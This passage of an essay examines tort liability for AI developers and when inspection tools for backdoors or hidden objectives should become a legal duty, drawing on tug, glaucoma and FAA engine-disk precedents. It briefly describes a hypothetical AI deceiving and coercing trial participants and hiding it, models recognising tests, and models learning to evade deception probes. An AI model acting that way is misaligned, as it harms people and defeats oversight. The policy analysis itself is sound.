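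Weil would make developers pay for catastrophes that their systems risked but did not cause. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a clinical trial, then hides what it did. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe left it unable to pay.

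Weil admits that courts would resist awarding these punitive damages. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Courts also dislike awards that are many times the compensation, and in this example the award would be 200 times the compensation. The method also fails if a catastrophe comes without any smaller accident first. In an online comment, Weil conceded that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that reveal the large risk without doing much about the risk itself, and said that the formula for damages would have to allow for this.

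Compulsory insurance for training and releasing advanced models is the more practical of Weil's proposals in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If no insurer offered an affordable policy, a developer without enough capital to cover the risk itself could not release the model. Insurers would want to see inspection results before setting a price, so a developer would have a reason to look for defects even if it expected to be bankrupt before any victim won a case. But insurers cannot cover a trillion-dollar loss either, so the most extreme risks would remain partly uninsured.

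A different objection to strict liability for smaller harms is that many people already have some insurance against injury. Geistfeld argues that strict liability would duplicate much of that cover, and that injured people would lose overall if the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case, according to the kind of risk that remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for market losses, because a crash hits everyone at once and the adviser cannot prevent it.

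Internal defects meet only some of Logue's conditions. The developer is usually the company best able to reduce them. But a single backdoor could injure thousands of a model's users in one week, and such losses are harder to insure than unrelated accidents.

### Does strict liability remove the fear of evidence?

Ramakrishnan thinks that making a developer pay whether or not it was careful removes, at best, only part of its reason to avoid learning about its model's flaws. Evidence that the developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when they are angry. Lawmakers could abolish both kinds of damages, but compensation alone is often too weak to make companies careful.

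Even under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the model caused the harm, and an inspection can supply that proof. If 30% of valid claims over the $500 million defect succeed without an inspection, the developer's expected liability is $3 million. Inspecting the model reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $6 million. But if the developer's reports help injured people win half of the remaining cases, its expected liability is still $3 million, and it has spent $2.53 million without reducing that liability.

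Under negligence, the same reports could help the developer, because they are evidence that it took care. This is the best argument for keeping a fault-based rule. A thorough inspection that missed a flaw is a defence to negligence, but under strict liability it is at most an argument against punitive damages.

Developers can also avoid creating evidence by choosing how to release a model. A developer's own service may log a criminal's use of the model, but if the developer publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan observes that this rewards the riskier form of release under either rule, but that under negligence a court may also find a developer careless if it had no good reason to publish the weights. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies a related problem in medicine, where developers can design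 both an AI system's recommendations and the records that courts will later use to assign liability. A developer of a language model could similarly decide not to save the model's activations.

Lawsuits can bring hidden facts to light. In a negligence case, the injured person's lawyers have to investigate what the developer tested, discussed and decided to skip. Under strict liability, they can win without proving fault, so they have less reason to look. Ramakrishnan notes that lawyers for injured people have helped start car recalls, and cites research suggesting that companies fear harm to their reputation more than the damages they pay. He doesn't think this justifies making injured people do unnecessary work, but it does mean strict liability could leave the public knowing less.

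### Presuming unpredictability

Another approach is to presume that the developer's model is dangerous and let the developer show otherwise. Courts often ask whether a harm was foreseeable. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people are fairly good at foreseeing what other people will do but bad at foreseeing what an AI model will do, because a model can sound human and then fail in ways no human would. Developers could foresee much more if they did the research, but they have the least incentive to do it.

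Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, having independent testers try it on a representative range of real uses, releasing data and code that others can check, and requiring a review before any new use. A developer that did no testing could not argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

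The proposal puts developers who stay silent at a disadvantage, as the example requires. It also fits the evidence about AI better than a presumption that the developer knew of a particular flaw, because these models are generally unpredictable. But the presumption against using AI wherever it could cause serious harm seems too broad. It would apply to a tool that helps doctors find tumours, even if doctors without the tool missed more of them. A developer could also apparently rebut the presumption with behavioural tests alone, although Rane calls interpretability research one of the building blocks of responsibility. Such tests would miss important evidence about models that recognise when they are being tested.

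Wagner's proposal for chemicals is more specific about how the burden of proof would move. If a manufacturer had not published a minimum set of safety tests, an injured person would have to show only that the tests were missing, that the exposure was normal or foreseeable, and that the product could plausibly have caused their serious illness. A court would then presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If the manufacturer had done the minimum tests, the injured person would again have to prove causation. A manufacturer that completed a full set of state-of-the-art tests, published the results and found little risk would be immune, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. Companies would get five to ten years to prepare.

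She based this on a distinction between facts that nobody can discover and facts that nobody has paid to discover. For example, researchers would need six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million. She would not blame a manufacturer for skipping that experiment, but she would for skipping a simple laboratory test. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not be blamed for missing a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, but would be blamed for missing a crude one that a published scanner would catch.

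Under Wagner's plan, a manufacturer whose minimum tests produced a worrying result would have little legal reason to do more, because the injured person would then have to prove causation under the ordinary rules. Wagner accepted this weakness because she thought clear requirements mattered more than fixing it. An AI rule need not have the same weakness, since a developer that ignores a worrying result may already be negligent.

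Any rule that rewards testing can also reward useless testing. Suppose the presumption covers every defect, and injured people win 90% of valid claims against a developer that has not rebutted it but only 30% against one that has. A developer expects to pay $9 million in damages if it does nothing, $3 million if it buys a worthless inspection, and $1.8 million if it buys the real one. The worthless inspection saves $6 million, and upgrading to the real one saves only another $1.2 million, which is less than the upgrade costs.

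Courts should require a developer that wants to rebut the presumption that it knew of a defect to show that its tools could find planted flaws of the relevant kind and that it followed up any alarms they raised. Proof that it carried out an inspection should not be enough. With these requirements, a rebuttable presumption gives developers a better reason to look than either an actual knowledge rule or strict liability, because a developer risks liability if it stays ignorant and has a defence if it inspects well.

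### Penalties, protection and outside audits

Lawmakers could also directly punish developers that fail to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it made no reasonable effort to discover and disclose the harm or did not employ competent outside investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. He also suggests penalties for developers that did not take a precaution that a comparable developer had taken and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

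If 30% of valid claims succeed in the example, doubling the damages would raise the saving from inspection to $2.4 million, which is not quite enough to justify inspecting. Tripling them would raise it to $3.6 million. But only developers that lose in court pay extra damages, and a developer that has avoided creating evidence may never lose. Extra damages also don't deter a company that is already bankrupt, so personal liability for directors is more promising for the largest risks. The penalty for ignoring a competitor's precaution would help a laboratory that builds a better tool, because competitors that heard of the tool would risk the penalty if they ignored it.

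Wagner (2022) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that courts should make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could order a company to pay for research into the harm it may have caused. A court could similarly order a developer to pay for an independent inspection of a retired model. The inspection would produce evidence after an injury, and developers who expected one would have less to gain from staying ignorant beforehand.

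A safe harbour instead protects developers that meet a standard. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes two versions. In the first, developers accept a central regulator, either public or private, in return for immunity or firm limits on their liability. In the second, the industry or a standards body defines best practice, and developers that follow it are protected. A start-up could still try something new under the second version and rely on its insurance. The article warns that politics could distort a central regulator's work, and that courts might gradually weaken a safe harbour based on best practice.

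For internal inspection, the larger danger is that a safe harbour could set the wrong standard. If the standard required only behavioural tests, a developer that passed them would gain no further legal protection by looking inside the model. If it named a particular scanner, developers would have little legal reason to build a better one. Wagner's version avoids part of this problem, because a manufacturer must prove that its tests were state-of-the-art, publish them and show that they found little risk.

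*Hyperdimensional* argues for a third arrangement, in which AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and each business customer. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits. A hospital would presumably ask more detailed questions about inspections than a florist would. The contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a third party injured by a backdoor would have had no say in the terms. *Hyperdimensional* acknowledges that the system would not suit catastrophic risks.

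Another option is to keep inspection findings out of court. Texas does this for some environmental audits, but a company can lose the protection if it finds a violation and does not promptly start to correct it. A developer can already have its lawyers commission an inspection, which may keep the report confidential, though not the facts it describes. A law like Texas's for AI would make developers less afraid to look, but it would not be enough in the example, because if the protection kept successful claims at 30% under strict liability, an inspection would save the developer only $1.2 million.

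Full protection would also hide the best evidence from people with good claims, including proof that a developer found a flaw and released the model anyway. A narrower rule would be better. Courts could refuse to treat an honest report of an uncertain finding as an admission that the model was defective, but still let jurors see what the developer did next, including whether executives ignored the report.

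Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate their models. He also thinks the law must give independent auditors or officials the power to check that they do.

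Weil would still rely mainly on liability. He argues that regulators know less than developers, and that rules can make companies follow established safety practices but are poor at making them search for new ones. That is a good reason not to rely on audits alone, but it doesn't justify letting developers decide for themselves whether the first inspection is worthwhile. The $2.53 million inspection averts $4 million of harm even if no injured person could prove a case, and a law that requires it applies equally to every developer, so none gains an advantage by staying ignorant. The auditors would need access to the weights and a duty to look for flaws themselves, which goes beyond the White House accord.

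## How should the duty change as the tools improve?

A law that named a particular inspection tool could be out of date within a year, because researchers keep improving the tools and developers keep changing the models. Negligence law adapts more easily, since reasonable care depends on which precautions are available at the time. But it doesn't specify when a new precaution becomes required, so courts have had to decide when an industry has waited too long to adopt one.

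### Radios and eye tests

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. A radio forecast at ten in the evening had predicted worse weather, but both masters' own radios didn't work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

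In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held a tug owner liable for not supplying radios, although only one company on the coast did so, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. An adequate set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave warnings a crew could not get any other way. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of that morning's forecast, which was milder than the evening one. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sheltered too if he had heard the evening forecast.

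In this decision, Hand was writing about a finished product that any tug owner could buy. His reasoning would not have applied if the only working radio had been a prototype in one company's laboratory.

A later court went further. Barbara Helling first saw two eye specialists about her short sight in 1959. They did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968, when she was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision to glaucoma. One of the specialists thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 of them had it.

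In *Helling v. Carey*, Hunter (1974) quoted Hand and held for the Washington Supreme Court that the specialists were negligent as a matter of law, so a jury had to decide only the damages. He described the pressure test as simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and thought it would certainly have revealed the disease. Three judges who agreed with the result thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, since the specialists had done everything their profession expected.

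Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, criticised the court's account of the test. Some people have high eye pressure without glaucoma, others have glaucoma with normal pressure, and the instrument can scratch the eye. He also saw no clear limit to the new duty. Doctors have many cheap, safe tests for rare diseases, including blood counts and electrocardiograms, and the court's reasoning might require all of them for every patient.

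False alarms strengthen his criticism. According to *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening* (1981), only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has glaucoma. The ratio would be much worse among younger patients. If 1% of healthy people under 40 had raised pressure, testing 25,000 people in that age group would produce about 250 false alarms for each real case. Further tests could sort these out, but the court did not count their cost.

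Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that required a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". Peizer quotes a committee report that gives the purpose as restoring the earlier rule. The statute did not quite do that, because the same court decided in 1983 that it required the care of a reasonably prudent practitioner, as Andersen (1986) recounts in *Watson v. Hockett*. Doctors' usual practice is relevant evidence of what such care requires, but it is not conclusive.

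AI developers have a weaker claim to this deference than doctors. Peizer thought courts had trusted medical custom because concern for patients shapes it, whereas profit often determines business customs like the tug owners'. Most AI developers are businesses too. But his worry about where to stop applies fully to them, because an expert can always think of another probe to run on a model. Even a cheap and harmless inspection therefore cannot be obligatory until somebody has measured how well it works.

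### How aviation measured its inspections

On 19 July 1989 the fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls, and the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter from America's transport accident investigators, reports that 111 of the 296 people on board died. The break had started at a hard alpha flaw, a small, brittle region in the disk's titanium.

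The airline had inspected the disk six times. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the crash, the disk had a crack about half an inch long. The inspector missed it, even though he used a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and makes them visible. The NTSB suggested that he might not have turned the disk far enough to see the part behind its supporting cable, or that he might have given the centre only a quick look because cracks rarely showed up there. United's inspection requirements complied with federal regulations and generally matched other airlines' practice.

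At the time, engineers gave each disk a "safe life", a number of flights after which the airline had to retire it. They calculated this for normal metal and made no explicit allowance for a hidden flaw. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked engine manufacturers whether they could do better. The result was a new method, which the FAA's *Damage Tolerance for High Energy Turbine Engine Rotors* (2001) sets out for new titanium designs. It works roughly as follows:

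1. Estimate how many flaws of each size remain in finished disks, using figures per million pounds of titanium.
2. Calculate how many flights a crack would take to grow from each flaw until the disk breaks, assuming that it starts growing on the first flight.
3. Look up the probability that a given inspection will find a flaw of each size.
4. Combine these into a predicted failure rate, and compare it with a target of one failure per billion flights for each component.

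If the predicted failure rate is too high, the manufacturer can change the design, the material, the inspections or the retirement age. In one of the FAA's examples, inspectors reject any disk that returns an ultrasonic echo at least as strong as the one from a reference hole 3/64 of an inch wide. The predicted failure rate is 1.3 per billion flights, so the design does not pass. If inspectors also reject disks with echoes half as strong, the rate falls to 0.99 per billion and the design passes.

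In a second example, mechanics take the disk out of the engine less often, so flaws have longer to grow and the rate rises to 1.2 per billion. The solution is that once a disk has made 12,300 flights without an inspection, mechanics must inspect it the next time they remove that section of the engine.

AI developers and their regulators could copy several features of this system. A manufacturer may use the FAA's standard detection probabilities without further proof if it inspects under similar conditions, but it needs a well-documented demonstration to claim better ones. Each manufacturer should also run its calculations on a shared test case and check that the answer falls within a set range. The equivalent for AI would be a common set of decoy models on which every inspection team had to demonstrate its ability.

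The FAA also recognised that inspections can do harm. Accident records showed that maintenance mistakes caused about as many of these engine failures as flawed materials and manufacturing did. The FAA therefore preferred inspections when mechanics already had the engine apart. A developer takes a similar risk if it retrains a sound model because of a false alarm, since retraining could introduce a real flaw.

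The method had a large gap because the FAA had the necessary data only for titanium. In 2016 a nickel alloy disk burst in the engine of an American Airlines jet on a runway in Chicago. The NTSB found that ultrasonic inspections during manufacture had missed a flaw inside the metal. Mechanics checked the disk in 2007 and 2011 with methods for finding cracks at or near the surface. It failed after 10,984 of its permitted 15,000 flights. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' conclusion that an ultrasonic inspection at the last check would "most likely" have found the cracks. Southwest Research Institute (2021) announced a $1.6 million FAA contract to develop better inspections for nickel.

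Even a good instrument depends on the person who reads it. The NTSB (2021) investigated another engine failure, in which a fan blade broke where thermal images from 2010 and 2015 had both shown a signal. The 2015 inspection record noted "paint". A detection rate for the camera alone would have been misleading, as would one for a tool that shows an AI investigator a suspicious feature the investigator never follows up.

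### When is a tool ready to require?

The court cases and the FAA's rules suggest five questions for deciding whether a careful developer would have used a tool. No court has adopted them, and they are an inference from other industries:

1. How often does it find flaws in blind audits?
2. How often does it flag sound models?
3. Has it found flaws that nobody planted?
4. Is it affordable, given the harm the model could do?
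5. Can developers other than its inventor use it?

A tool for inspecting AI models needs a separate detection rate for each kind of defect, such as backdoors or hidden objectives, just as the FAA's detection probabilities depend on the size of the flaw. Whoever measures these rates should use models similar in size and training to the developer's, and should test the whole inspection, including the people or agents who interpret the results.

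Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a tool finds 10 of 20 planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. False alarm rates are even harder to establish. To be 95% confident that a tool flags fewer than 1% of sound models, an auditor would have to test it on about 300 sound models and get no alarms. No developer has 300 large models available for this test, so the auditor would have to rely partly on smaller models or on retrained copies of one model.

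How good the rates need to be depends on cost. In the invented example from earlier, a model has a 2% chance of a defect that would cause $500 million of harm, and following up each alarm costs $5 million. The table shows the lowest detection rate at which an inspection is worth its cost, with and without a $20 million loss from delay after each alarm.

| Cost of inspection | False alarm rate | Break-even detection rate | Break-even rate if alarms cause delay |
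|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10% | 25% | 47% |
| $2 million | 1% | 21% | 24% |
| $0.2 million | 10% | 7% | 28% |
| $0.2 million | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |

Cutting the cost of the inspection makes the most difference when alarms are cheap to resolve. If each alarm delays a release, cutting false alarms tenfold makes slightly more difference than cutting the inspection's cost tenfold. Researchers who want other developers to adopt their tools should therefore care about false alarms at least as much as about detection.

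At the bottom of the table, reasonable care could require a developer to use a tool that misses 97% of defects. That is sensible if the tool costs almost nothing to use, but the developer could not treat a clean result as evidence of safety. With a detection rate of 3% and a false alarm rate of 1%, a clean result lowers the chance of a defect only from 2% to 1.96%. A court should therefore decide whether it was careless to skip a tool separately from whether a clean result is reassuring.

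Developers can't measure a detection rate for natural flaws before release, but they could estimate one afterwards. Whenever a serious flaw is found in a released model, the developer could run its inspection tools on the stored weights and record which of them would have caught it. After twenty or thirty such cases, it would have a rough detection rate for natural flaws, at least for those that eventually become apparent. Because backdoors are usually planted on purpose, the useful evidence for them is whether a tool still works against an attacker who knows how it works.

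In *The T.J. Hooper*, it was easy to judge that radios were available, because the tug masters had bought their own. A published tool with working code is available in much the same way, but a secret method should count only against the laboratory that has it.

A tool does not have to do well on all five questions. A court could reasonably require a nearly free scan for a catastrophic flaw on the evidence of a handful of good blind audits. It should need better evidence to require an open-ended audit that costs millions. By these standards, scanners for crude backdoors are probably closest to ready. Tools that describe a model's activations in words have helped with a few natural flaws, but nobody has established how often they miss flaws or raise false alarms across a range of large models.

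### Inspecting models again after release

If a better tool appears a year after a developer releases a model, any duty to use it depends partly on whether the developer still controls the model.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers supplies it anew to customers every day. A car maker that learned of a better brake test in June would have to consider it for cars sold in July, and the developer should likewise have to consider a better inspection for next month's users. The European Union's new product liability directive has a similar effect because it extends the development-risk defence to the period when the product is under the manufacturer's control.

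American law is less strict about products that have already been sold. Section 10 of the 1998 *Restatement* makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. It lists four conditions. The seller must know, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm. The seller must be able to identify the people who need the warning and reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk. Those people must be able to receive the warning and act on it. And the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

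Section 10 does not expressly require a seller to keep testing old products. Its commentary treats constant monitoring as too burdensome for most products, although courts have traditionally expected it of drug makers. But a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect an unknown risk may have to investigate, especially if the danger is great. A developer has such grounds if a new tool has just found a hidden objective in a sister model that had the same training, but not merely because the tool exists.

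Under section 11, a seller generally has to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation requires it. A seller that starts a recall voluntarily must also carry it out with reasonable care. The commentary explains that a broader duty could penalize makers for improving their products, because every safer version might oblige them to recall the older ones. The same concern applies to inspection tools, since a laboratory would hesitate to invent a better tool if using it once meant re-examining every model it had ever released.

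Comparing costs with expected harm again gives a rough answer. Suppose the model in the invented example passed its first inspection, which left a 1.2% chance of a defect, and that half of the possible harm, $250 million, is still to come. The expected harm is $3 million. A new tool costs $0.2 million, finds half of the remaining defects and flags 1% of sound models. It averts $1.5 million of expected harm for about $0.28 million, including follow-up, so the developer should use it. If the developer is about to retire the model and only $25 million of possible harm remains, the same inspection averts $0.15 million, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth doing.

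Aviation regulators made a similar distinction. The FAA ordered inspections of disks already in service where it had a specific reason for concern, but it did not apply its 2001 method to existing designs. After Sioux City, it issued a directive on disks of the type that had failed, and the manufacturer began replacing suspect ones. After the Chicago accident, FlightGlobal reports, the FAA proposed mandatory ultrasonic inspections of related disks. The manufacturer, GE, asked airlines to inspect those made before 2000 during regular shop visits. About 1,400 were still in service.

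Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. The developer can stop distributing the flawed version, publish a corrected one, ask hosting sites to take down copies, and write to the large companies it knows are using the model. It will not reach everyone, and some users will have retrained the model and released it under another name. A public warning about a backdoor also helps attackers find it. The developer could reduce that danger by telling the main hosts and users privately and waiting until they have a fix before announcing the problem, as software companies often do with security bugs.

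These measures might satisfy section 10, which requires only what a reasonable seller would do, but they would not remove much of the danger. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore inspect them more thoroughly than it would inspect a model it can withdraw. If a better tool is a few months away, waiting for it may be a reasonable precaution before an irreversible release.

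### Who should decide that a tool is ready?

Courts are useful because they can find a whole industry careless. Neither the tug owners nor the eye specialists would have condemned their own customs. But courts are slow. Hand's decision came four years after the barges sank, and *Helling* came more than five years after the diagnosis. By the time a court approves an AI inspection tool, researchers may have replaced it.

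Courts are also poor at writing technical rules. Peizer cites a 1927 decision in which Justice Holmes required drivers to stop, look and listen before crossing railway lines, and sometimes to get out of the car. Seven years later, Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be futile or dangerous, and warned judges against setting standards without experience to base them on. A court that finds a developer negligent for skipping a scan should be careful not to rule that every developer must run it.

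Standards bodies can draw on the industry's own engineers and agree on common measurements. The FAA's target failure rate came from this kind of consensus. But reaching it took more than eleven years after the Sioux City crash, and companies that help write a standard may favor one they already meet. The minimum standards that six American companies have promised for January 2027 carry the same risk.

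Regulators can order an inspection within months, as the FAA did in 1989, and can demand failure data that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. They need that data to regulate well. The FAA could estimate how many flaws a disk contains because the industry had decades of experience with titanium, but it still warned that its figures were suitable for comparing designs, not for predicting absolute risk. No AI regulator has comparable data. A compulsory register of flaws found in released models would be a good start.

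Independent auditors are best placed to measure the tools. They can work with several developers, keep a private set of decoy models, and retest a tool whenever it changes. But they have conflicts of interest, because developers pay them and some of them sell their own inspection tools.

The most sensible arrangement would be for auditors to measure detection and false alarm rates, and for a regulator to publish the results for each kind of flaw and model. A developer could rely on the published rates or prove that its own rates were better. Courts would treat the published rates as strong evidence of what a careful developer should have done, but could still decide that the regulator had not kept up with improvements in the tools.

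### Will the tools keep up with the models?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for the equivalent of a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and expected researchers to develop it within five to ten years. He said Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but feared that extremely capable AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

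With 2027 a few weeks away, the tools have improved a great deal but do not meet that goal. Anthropic now examines its models' internals before release, but the best tool in AuditBench was behavioural, and the internal tools researchers tried in August 2026 did not improve predictions of models' behaviour. If "by 2027" means the end of that year, Anthropic has about a year left. The longer forecast, of 2030 to 2035, could still prove right.

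An injured person might quote such a forecast to show that a developer thought internal inspection was valuable, but the forecast is weak evidence of what any tool could do when a model was released. Courts should rely on rates measured at that time, and should not hold developers to an optimistic prediction or excuse them because of a pessimistic one.

Those rates may also get worse. A tool that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, much as data on titanium disks could not be used for nickel ones. New models may have a different structure, or do more of their reasoning in ways the tool was not built to read. Developers can also cause the problem themselves if they reward a model in training for passing a deception probe, because the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe does not detect. A developer should measure its tools again on each new generation of models, and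 should keep at least one tool out of training altogether.

Suppose the next model in the invented example could cause $1 billion of harm instead of $500 million, and the $2 million inspection now catches only 15% of defects instead of 40%. The expected harm is $20 million. The inspection averts $3 million of it and costs about $2.5 million, so it is still worth doing, but only barely. But $17 million of expected harm remains, compared with $6 million for the earlier model. A developer that ran the inspection, found nothing and released the model would have met its duty to inspect, but could still be negligent for releasing a model that its tools could no longer examine properly.
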